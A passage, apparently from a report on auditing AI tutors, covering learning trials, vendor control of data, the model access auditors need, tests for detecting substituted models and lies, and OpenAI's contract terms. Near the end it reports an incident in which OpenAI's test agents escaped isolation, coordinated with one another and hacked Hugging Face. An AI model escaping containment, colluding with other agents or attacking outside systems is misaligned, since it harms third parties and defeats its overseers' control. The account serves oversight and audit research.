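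| Children working alone | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the platform | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average minutes a week, over the whole trial | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Average minutes in weeks when they used it | 13.2 | 25.8 |

Children in District B averaged about five minutes a week on the platform over the whole trial. A vendor could truthfully report an average of nearly 26 minutes, which sounds close to the recommendation, by counting only the weeks in which children used it. Children who used the platform were also more likely to be high achievers already and less likely to receive special education, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated its benefit.

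The human helpers increased use by only about one minute a week in District A and four in District B, and reading scores didn't improve. Both groups had the platform, so the trials tested the helpers, not the AI tutor. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said that low use doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work, because the children never came close to the amount they needed. She is right, but a school that buys the platform should expect similarly low use unless it has a better way to get children to use it.

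More careful comparisons can produce encouraging results. Schechter and colleagues (2025) compared sixth-grade students who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, with others who had standard lessons. Coursemojo students scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state English test. Students who used the tool more also scored higher, though this is weaker evidence because good readers may have used it more. In a second comparison, Coursemojo students scored 10.5 points higher on a state reading test but no better on a different reading test. A vendor that could choose which test to report would have reason to choose the state test.

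#### Amira's reply

Amira is a widely used AI tutor that records children as they read aloud. In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who runs NSSA and is a researcher on the two-district trials, said no solid research showed that AI tutoring could work at scale in the United States. She said researchers' biggest finding was very low take-up.

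Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, replied that no similar teaching product had been the subject of so many independent studies with such consistently positive results. The company also says that extensive earlier research shows AI tutoring can work when schools implement it well.

Both sides could be right. A product can help the children who use it even if most children don't use it enough to benefit, and earlier research on tutoring software doesn't show what happens when a whole state adopts one product. Angel's claim would be easier to assess if Amira published, for each study, how many children were offered the tutor, how many used it as recommended, and how the results of all the children offered it compared with those of similar children who weren't.

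### Who pays, who holds the data and who can publish

A well-designed trial can still mislead if the vendor decides whether anyone sees the result. Suppose a vendor runs 20 trials of a tutor that has no effect. There is a 40% probability that at least one will show a statistically significant gain by chance. If the vendor publishes only that trial, readers cannot tell from it that the tutor has no effect.

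The trials differ in how well they guard against this:

| Trial | Money or interests | Where the usage records came from | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Research funds, mainly from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School | The researchers' own tutors | The researchers |
| Kestin and colleagues | Researchers declared no competing interest | The Harvard team's own tutor | The researchers |
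| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Google made the model and Eedi runs the platform | Eedi's platform | The two companies |
| Robinson and colleagues | Accelerate, a nonprofit that funds education research | A vendor's platform | The researchers, without naming the product |
| Accelerate's evaluations | Accelerate | Vendors' products | Accelerate |

The Turkish and Harvard researchers avoided vendor control by building their own tutors. This made their trials more independent but less useful to buyers, because those tutors aren't for sale. Robinson and colleagues tested a real product and published disappointing results, but a school can't tell from the paper whether it uses the same one.

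Bastani's and Robinson's teams also preregistered their trials, publicly recording their plans in advance. Researchers who do this can't easily switch to a more favorable outcome later. Preregistration also leaves a record of unpublished trials, so a university could reasonably ask a vendor for a list of every trial it has registered, as well as the results.

Accelerate is trying to test real products and publish the results independently. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes evaluations that followed about 21,000 students in 14 states during the 2025–26 school year. Accelerate paired each vendor with an outside research partner, and the vendors and school districts agreed to take part before they knew the results. In September it promised to publish a summary of every study over the following few months, whether the findings were encouraging, disappointing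 or inconclusive.

That promise matters more than who paid, because it prevents a vendor from hiding a bad result. The design is less convincing, because the studies compare students who used a tool with similar students who didn't, without assigning the tool at random. Researchers can match students on earlier test scores more easily than on enthusiasm. Accelerate mentions one student who spent her free time on a language-learning app instead of playing games, and she might well have made good progress without the app. Accelerate also chose vendors whose products were already established in schools, so the results may be better than a typical product would achieve.

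A university can avoid most of these weaknesses by running its own randomised trial. It can give the tutor to half its seminar groups in autumn and the rest in spring, which is fairer than denying it to anyone for the whole year, and compare the two halves' exam results at the end of autumn. It needs the vendor's usage records only to find out how much the students who used the tutor gained, and those records should include everyone who was offered it. The university also needs the vendor not to change the tutor before the exam, or at least to report any changes, because randomised trials assume a stable product and, as Brookings points out, developers constantly update theirs.

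## Which claims need access to the model itself?

If a vendor replaces the underlying model after a learning trial, the trial no longer shows whether the tutor works. An auditor might conclude that she has to inspect the model itself.

An auditor can usually test all four claims about a tutor without access to the model's internals. She needs enough questions, the right records and a set of replies saved earlier, which she can use to check that the tutor she tested is the one in use. Access to the internals matters more when she suspects the vendor of misleading her or wants to look for failures too rare to turn up in her questions.

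### From replies to weights

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. It uses the last list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. After "your loop stops one step too", it might give "early" a probability of 90% and "soon" 8%. The software picks one token, and the process repeats.

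How much of this an auditor can see depends on her level of access:

- With output-only access, she sends messages and reads the replies.
- With word probabilities, she also sees how likely the model was to choose each token, and often a few of the alternatives.
- With access to internal calculations, she can read the numbers that the layers produce while the model works on a reply.
- With the weights, she can run the model herself, retrain it, or search systematically for messages that make it fail.

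Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the lowest level of access to a model black-box, the highest white-box and anything in between grey-box. They also describe an arrangement in which auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers but can't copy the model's weights.

Even word probabilities are often unavailable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 companies that sold access to language models in March 2025. OpenAI supplied probabilities for the 20 most likely next words at each step, while four companies, including Anthropic, supplied none. These services were for software developers, and a student's chat window would normally show no probabilities.

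Access to logs and documents is separate from access to the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for information such as source code, training data, deployment details and the results of a company's own tests. An auditor could have the underlying model's weights without knowing what instructions the vendor added or what the tutor told students, or have every conversation without access to the weights. Different companies often hold the weights and the records, so one may agree to help the auditor while the other refuses.

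### How much does extra access help?

Until recently, people argued about access mostly from principle. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November, measured what it contributes. They varied the auditor's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power.

For each audit task, the researchers trained small neural networks called probes to do the auditor's job. Each probe learned from examples with known answers and was then tested on new ones. The researchers measured computing power by the probe's size in parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns). They tried many combinations of the three resources and ran each one 64 times to separate real differences from luck.

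#### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that make a yes-or-no prediction. Each prediction depended on five numbers, one of which showed which of two groups a person belonged to. The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups. If a classifier averages 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the gap is 0.15. The probe had to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries.

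With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from access makes sense, because the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the classifier.

The same reasoning should apply to a tutor. Suppose it explains problems properly in 90% of its replies to fluent messages, but in only 80% when the same questions contain a language learner's errors. With 50 messages of each kind, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 14 points, so an auditor could easily miss it. With 500 of each, the margin is about four points. She could not find out whether the explanations were any good by reading the model's internal calculations.

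#### Spotting a substituted answer

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the classifier's response to another. The researchers made the substitution hard to notice by choosing a similar query that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Using 1,500 small classifiers, they tested whether the probe could tell substituted responses from honest ones.

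They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. This is different from the percentage of verdicts that are correct. A probe that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

When the probe had access only to the final predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per classifier, because a bare "yes" doesn't indicate which question it answers. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more information about the original query. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. That average includes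 probes with very few queries or very little computing power. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more queries brought little improvement.

An auditor who sees only a tutor's replies can still catch some tricks. Tutors reply in paragraphs rather than with a yes or no, so any programmer would notice if the vendor presented an answer about recursion as an answer about loops. A vendor could more realistically give the auditor's account a better model than students get. The experiment didn't cover that, because the better model would be answering the auditor's real questions.

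#### Detecting lies

The lie-detection task used four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and instructions that the probe couldn't see called for either honesty or deception. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. These are the average AUROC scores:

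| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 30 times as many transcripts could therefore almost make up for having no internal access. The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of access, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The value of access varied between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so looking inside Mistral's could improve the score much more.

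The scores were much worse for unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most transcripts, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, the model denied knowing an answer when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and the probes for two models did no better than guessing on these lies. More transcripts often made the results on new kinds worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the signs of one particular kind of lie.

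An auditor can use an answer key or an economist to check whether a tutor's replies are correct, without a lie detector. A false explanation misleads a student whether or not the model could have given a true one. Lie detection could help explain why a tutor keeps telling students that their wrong answers are right. If the model's calculations contain the right answer, new instructions might solve the problem, but if the calculations don't contain it, the vendor may need a better model. Judging by the results on unfamiliar lies, current lie-detection probes aren't reliable enough to distinguish these cases.

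None of the systems in these experiments was a tutor. Two of the tasks used very small classifiers, and the third used a benchmark in which the models lied mostly because they were told to. Better audit methods might also achieve more with the same resources. The results are still useful when negotiating with a vendor that refuses internal access. An auditor testing fairness can reasonably accept thousands of extra queries instead, but those may not be enough for an auditor looking for substituted answers.

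### Can replies show which model is running?

An auditor can detect some changes of model from replies alone if she has a reference sample, meaning replies that definitely came from the model the company claims to use. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this comparison in *Model Equality Testing*.

The auditor sends the same questions several times to the service and to the reference model, with the same settings. She counts the positions where two replies to the same question have the same token. Suppose two reference replies match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service, but a reference reply and a service reply match in only 9. She adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, giving 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to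 chance, she shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

With about ten replies to each of 25 questions, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes to a model, such as compression. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove that the service is worse, since the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems.

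#### Where the reference sample comes from

If the weights are public, the auditor can run an authentic copy herself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply from the service to each question. The auditor ranks that reply against many replies from her own copy. If the models are the same, the service's replies should be spread evenly through the rankings. The questions can look like ordinary ones, which makes it harder for a company to recognise an audit and behave better during it.

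Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, and these can look like a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. It scores each reply by how improbable its words are under the claimed model, adjusts for settings that shift the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain unusual. In 13 of the 16 cases tried, the test had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of catching a company that secretly sent one request in ten to another model. When the researchers recalibrated the two earlier tests to allow for the same range of settings, neither caught the main substitute. One request in ten is much harder to catch than a complete replacement, so this doesn't overturn Gao and colleagues' results.

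Many tutors run on models whose weights are secret, so the reference sample has to come from the model company's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 services from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, but the resellers' versions got about 37%. A tutoring company with a normal contract is much less likely to receive a fake model, but an outsider can detect one without seeing any weights.

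An auditor can even estimate how many requests go to a substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings, because models differ in which "random" outputs they produce most often. The method needs samples from a trusted service and from the likely substitutes. When 30% of requests went to a substitute that was distinct enough to test for, they detected it 85% of the time on average. A tutor might refuse these requests, because vendors often instruct their tutors to stick to the course.

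#### Using the tested tutor as the reference

A tutor's hidden instructions create a larger problem. In the API-TAIL experiments, one honest service added its own standing instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Every tutor has such instructions, so an auditor who compared a tutor with the bare model it runs on would probably find a difference even if the vendor had told the truth about the model.

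She can avoid this by comparing the tutor with itself. During a learning trial, someone sends it 25 standard questions ten times each, from fresh student accounts, and keeps the 250 replies. A year later, the auditor repeats this and compares the two sets using Gao and colleagues' test, which they designed partly for comparing a service with itself at an earlier date. The comparison would cover the whole deployed system, including the instructions and filters. But nobody can collect the first sample after the tutor has changed, so a university that runs a trial should save one even if it plans no audit.

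*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the reply. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so the auditor only has to watch how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test that uses replies alone. The auditor has to set the temperature as low as possible, which a student's page wouldn't normally allow, so the vendor would have to help.

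A vendor could honestly but wrongly tell an auditor that nothing had changed, because not every change is deliberate. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

The auditor can't tell from a positive result what changed. The vendor may have replaced the model, or a lecturer may have uploaded new notes. To find out which, the auditor needs dated records of the model, instructions and course material. She then needs a new sample of conversations to see whether the change matters to students.

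A negative result is not conclusive either. Cai and colleagues found that Gao's method usually flagged compressed versions of smaller models little more often than it would flag an unchanged model. They suggest trusted hardware, in which a protected part of the computer certifies which model it ran, but the model company would have to adopt it. Most tutors probably don't need this much protection. If hundreds of replies from the old and new versions are indistinguishable, students are unlikely to learn much less from the new one, though it could still have a rare fault that the old one didn't.

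### When replies aren't enough

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against auditing a model from its outputs alone. No auditor can try every possible message, so a clean set of replies can't prove that a failure never happens. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't test the tutor's parts separately. If a filter blocks harmful replies from a model that often produces them, the tutor looks safe until someone changes the filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

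They give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can see only the model's replies has to keep testing examples. If she can see inside the model, she can check whether its calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, she has stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently. This check would rarely settle whether a tutor is fair, because any good language model's calculations will reflect that a student is writing in a second language. The auditor would still have to read the replies to find out whether the student got a worse explanation.

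In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an informative audit needs at least output-only access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The two positions are compatible, but for tutors Cen and Alur's is more urgent, since documents about a model can't show how a vendor's finished product behaves. However, they go too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, because that is true only if the auditor gets the same system as the students.

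#### Assurance levels

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how far she trusts the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for auditing the safety and security of the companies that build the most advanced models. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates:

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
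|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Replies and word probabilities from several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some internal calculations, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
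| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All weights, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and recommended it as a baseline. They recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies and said the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

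A university wants to know whether a tutor explains economics properly, so it has no reason to pay for most of this, such as checks for secret training runs. But two of the proposals would transfer well. First, AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, while an AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for this. For a tutor, this check should come first, because it can be cheap and every other result depends on it. Second, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of a tutor would then name the version of the model and instructions it covered, so a university could tell whether a vendor's certificate applied to the current product.

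### The least access for each claim

The table applies only if the vendor gives the auditor the same tutor that students use and doesn't tamper with the logs. If she can't rely on that, she should test through ordinary student accounts that the vendor can't identify as hers, and she may also need internal access or trusted hardware.

| Claim | Least access that can test it | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
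| The replies are correct and teach well | Output-only access to the deployed tutor, plus a random sample of logs to find out how common faults are | Human tutors in the LearnLM trial found faults by reading the model's messages | Replies to an auditor's questions are as good as those students get |
| Students learn more | No access to the model or logs, but control over who gets the tutor, and marks from an exam without AI | The trials in Turkey and at Harvard measured learning from test results | The result still holds after the vendor updates the tutor |
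| The tutor treats groups fairly | Output-only access with hundreds of matched messages, or logs linked to the university's student records | Goyal and colleagues found that queries helped more than access, but only in small classifiers | The same is true of a tutor's written explanations |
| The tested system is the one in use | Output-only access, plus replies saved from the tested version | Gao and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues detected differences or changes in language models from replies alone | The tests also work on a complete tutor with hidden instructions and changing course material |

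## Where does a vendor's control defeat the check?

An external examiner can usually see the marked work and the marking criteria, rely on the essays staying the same, and expect a reply when she raises a serious point. A university that buys an AI tutor may have good access to its students' conversations, but it has much less power over changes to the tutor and usually can't make the vendor answer criticism. With OpenAI's products, at least, the vendor's control weakens the check more by making the evidence out of date than by hiding it.

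This section examines OpenAI because British students most often name ChatGPT as the tool their university provides. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* covers ChatGPT Edu, the edition for universities, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT for Teachers, which individual teachers can sign up for, has separate terms. Anthropic, Google and Khan Academy write their own contracts, so a university buying from them would have to check each point again.

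| Condition | External examiner | University with ChatGPT Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Can ask for more scripts | Can download every conversation in its workspace, if it does so in time |
| Criteria | Receives the marking criteria | Has to write its own |
| Stable object | A script stays the same | OpenAI can update the product, and owes notice only if it materially reduces what the product does |
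| Freedom to report | Reports to the university, and confidentially to its head if necessary | The agreement doesn't ban publishing test results, but it restricts some kinds of testing |
| Reply | At Queen Mary, an examination board has 30 days to answer a serious point | OpenAI has no duty to answer |
| Consequences | The university can re-mark or scale a whole group's work | The university can turn off some models or leave |

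### Who picks the conversations?

The university normally puts together an external examiner's sample, but with ChatGPT Edu an auditor can improve on that by choosing conversations at random. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a service for downloading conversations from a workspace, the set of accounts that a university manages. Once the workspace owner grants permission, the auditor can draw the sample from all of these conversations, and OpenAI has no part in the choice. The download includes chats that students have locked with a PIN, so the university should tell students that locking a chat doesn't hide it from an audit.

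The main difficulty is that the log service keeps data for only 30 days. A university that decided to audit its tutor at the end of a 12-week term would find only about the last third of the term's logs, unless it had been downloading them all along. It also has to maintain the software that downloads them. OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs in March 2026 and removed the old route in June, so a university that missed the announcement would have stopped collecting conversations.

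The university's control over the logs is also a weakness. Its administrators may be able to export, keep and delete conversations, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. A university that has spent heavily on a tutor and publicised it may be as reluctant as the vendor to see a bad result. An outside auditor should therefore draw the sample herself rather than accept a file an administrator has prepared.

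Students can help the auditor check whether any conversations are missing from the university's download. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Edu users export their own conversations if an administrator allows it, except in workspaces that have set a region for storing data. The auditor could ask volunteers for 100 conversations and look for each one in the download. If she found them all, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of conversations like those were missing.

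None of this helps with students' personal accounts, or with a tutor another company has built on OpenAI's models. That company holds the conversations, and the university has only the access its contract provides.

### What is the tutor supposed to do?

OpenAI's agreement contains no standard of teaching that an auditor could use in place of marking criteria. The company promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it doesn't guarantee accurate replies, and it makes customers responsible for judging whether the replies suit their purposes. If ChatGPT explained inflation badly to a whole economics class, the university would probably struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

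A vendor's compliance documents may not help much, since EDDS Institute found that some products had the documents but no working safeguards. But a university can write its own rubric, because anyone who knows economics can judge an economics explanation without knowing how the model produced it. Secret criteria are a bigger problem when software gives a verdict without reasons, as Vanderbilt University found in 2023.

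#### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Turnitin, whose software universities use to check essays for plagiarism, added a detector for AI writing in April 2023. Vanderbilt University complained in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that it got less than 24 hours' notice, couldn't turn the detector off at first and couldn't see how it worked. Turnitin said only that the detector looked for patterns common in AI writing.

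Turnitin claimed that its AI detector wrongly flagged 1% of human work. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so it calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. This assumes that all 75,000 were human work, which is reasonable because ChatGPT came out only in late November that year.

Turnitin had some evidence for its claim of an error rate below 1%. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company tested the detector on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT. But the claim applied only to documents in which the detector found more than 20% AI writing. The detector could have been wrong more often about documents with lower scores, though teachers may also have taken those scores less seriously.

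Even an accurate error rate doesn't show how likely an accused student is to be innocent. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If AI wrote 1% of the 75,000 papers, the detector correctly flags 600 and wrongly flags about 740, so most of the accused students are innocent. If AI wrote 20% of the papers, it correctly flags 12,000 and wrongly flags 600, so about one accused student in 20 is innocent. To tell which case is closer to the truth, a university would need to know how many students use AI to write papers, which is what it wanted to learn from the detector.

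Vanderbilt turned the detector off after several months of using it, testing it and talking to Turnitin. The university could have estimated the detector's error rate without knowing how it worked, by running enough old essays through it. But a low error rate would have been little comfort to an accused student, because neither she nor her teacher could check why the detector had flagged her essay.

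### A tutor that changes

OpenAI may update its services, but the Services Agreement requires it to notify a university only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The university then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and has to give 30 days' notice if it does. *OpenAI Business Terms*, on the contract-tracking website ConductAtlas, described the same right in August 2026. This right wouldn't help much if an update made ChatGPT more likely to give complete answers, because OpenAI could reasonably say that the product now did more, even if students learned less.

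In practice OpenAI announces far more than its contract requires. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list changes to the university edition and to Enterprise, the similar edition for businesses. Administrators also control access to some new models. In September 2026, they had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before anyone could use it in ChatGPT's tools for programming and longer tasks, so a university could test it first.

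Other changes happen automatically. On 7 October OpenAI began moving ordinary chats in Enterprise workspaces to GPT-6, without a new preview period for administrators. People who had chosen "Latest" moved to GPT-6, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. If a university's workspace changed in the same way, two students in one seminar could have different tutors without realising it, and an auditor would have to separate their conversations by model.

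Choosing a specific model works only until OpenAI retires it. When GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI moved all Enterprise and Edu workspaces to its newest models and kept some older ones available for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Three removals in 2026 fell in the middle of the American spring semester. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o disappeared from ordinary chats on 13 February and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, and university customers could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April.

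Lecturers can easily build a course tutor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with their own instructions and files. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs. Its *GPTs (ChatGPT Enterprise version)* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date, though each university has to follow the notice for its own workspace. Lecturers can move their instructions to plugins, OpenAI's replacement, but an auditor would need to test the result as a new tutor. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also allow the company to remove any custom GPT at any time without notice.

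A tutor may change even if its builder does nothing. In *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a user of OpenAI's forum reported that after GPT-5.6 arrived, a custom GPT no longer reused information from an outside service when answering the next message. One complaint is weak evidence of a general fault, but a lecturer whose tutor did this could search her own settings without finding the cause.

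Companies that build tutors through OpenAI's API can offer more stability, because OpenAI kept the retired models available there and promised notice before removing them. A tutor company could therefore often keep the same model for a whole academic year, if it were willing to forgo a cheaper or more capable one.

### Tested in September, changed in November

Suppose a university finishes checking an economics tutor in September. In a randomised trial the previous spring, students with the tutor scored 2.4 marks higher in the exam than students without it. The auditor has confirmed from saved replies that the tutor hasn't changed since the trial. She has also read 299 random conversations and found no serious fault. Using 500 pairs of matched messages, she compared the tutor's replies to fluent writers with its replies to language learners and found no clear difference.

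Term starts on 21 September. On 2 November the vendor replaces the underlying model but keeps the same instructions and course material.

| What the university knew in September | Is it still true in November? |
|---|---|
| Students with the tutor scored 2.4 marks higher | It is still true of the old tutor, but nobody has measured the new one |
| Fewer than 1% of conversations have a serious fault | Unknown until the auditor reads a new sample |
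| The tutor explains equally well to language learners | Unknown until she repeats the test |
| The course material is correct | Yes, although the new model may use it differently |
| The auditor and her colleague apply the rubric in the same way | Mostly, but they may disagree about new kinds of fault |
| The university can download the logs | Yes, unless the vendor changed that too |

The spring trial still has some value because the vendor kept the tutor's instructions, and Bastani and colleagues found that one model could have very different effects on learning depending on its instructions. But the new model may follow them less strictly, or so strictly that it never stops asking questions. The trial therefore gives the university a reason to expect that the new tutor helps, but not evidence that it does.

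The auditor should first send her 25 standard questions again and compare the replies with those she saved. If they differ, she can read another 299 conversations in about 25 hours and repeat the matched messages. Another learning trial would take a term, and the vendor might change the model again before it ended. The university may reasonably run a trial only if the conversations look different in a way that could affect learning.

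The change is worse for a trial already under way. Suppose the old tutor would have raised marks by 3 over a 12-week term, the new one has no effect, and the benefit builds up evenly. If each tutor runs for six weeks, the measured gain is about 1.5 marks. With a standard deviation of 12 marks, detecting a gain of 3 takes about 256 students in each group, while detecting 1.5 takes about 1,024. A university that planned for the larger effect would probably detect no effect and might abandon a tutor that used to work.

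### Can the auditor test freely and publish?

OpenAI's Services Agreement does not itself ban publishing test results, though it incorporates a separate policy on sharing and publication. A university may give an auditor her own account, because it may authorise consultants as well as staff and students to use the service, but she may not use a student's password.

The restrictions on testing could be more of a problem. Customers may not get round usage limits, bypass protective measures, or extract data except in ways the service permits. OpenAI counts automatic extraction of data from ChatGPT as abuse, and its *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) prohibit it for teachers too. An auditor who wrote a script to send 1,000 messages through the chat page and collect the replies could therefore break the rules. She could type the messages by hand, which would be slow, or send them through the API, which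 is meant for automated use but might not give her the tutor that students use.

An auditor would also want to try talking the tutor into giving away an answer, since students will. It isn't clear whether that would count as bypassing a protective measure. The agreement also prohibits the customer from trying to discover the "underlying components" of the service, which could make a cautious lawyer wary of tests that identify the model. OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks the agreement. It might never object to a well-meant audit, but the uncertainty could be enough to deter a university.

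It is also unclear whether a university could publish the results, because neither it nor OpenAI may make a public statement about their relationship without written permission. The university could argue that an error rate is a statement about the tutor, not the relationship. That argument would be weaker if the university also criticised how OpenAI had handled its complaints.

#### Six days at OpenAI

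A company can also limit an investigation by agreeing its terms in advance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Goyal and colleagues describe only one external investigation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher on contract from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the investigation's findings and terms.

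The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behaviour

The investigation's scope did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also couldn't send messages to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well.

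OpenAI also chose the first records, about 285 transcripts of agents' work that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their findings are much more convincing because they could check the company's records for gaps.

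OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had agreed beforehand that they could describe the scope and terms. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions. External examiners also work by invitation, but they keep their jobs at other universities if they aren't invited back.

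Six days would be plenty of time to read 299 tutoring conversations. The agreed questions are a greater concern for universities, because a vendor could agree to an audit of factual accuracy, exclude learning, and then advertise that its tutor had passed an independent audit.

### What if the vendor ignores the findings?

OpenAI doesn't promise to correct defects. It may use a customer's feedback however it likes, but it doesn't have to respond. A university can take a formal dispute to binding arbitration after trying for 60 days to settle it informally. But if an auditor finds that the tutor gives poor hints, that probably isn't a breach of contract, so the university may have nothing to arbitrate.

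A reply also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack, drawing partly on the outside investigation, but METR didn't see the report before publication and had agreed not to examine the company's planned fixes. Universities can also be lax about following up, as QAA Scotland found at Glasgow.

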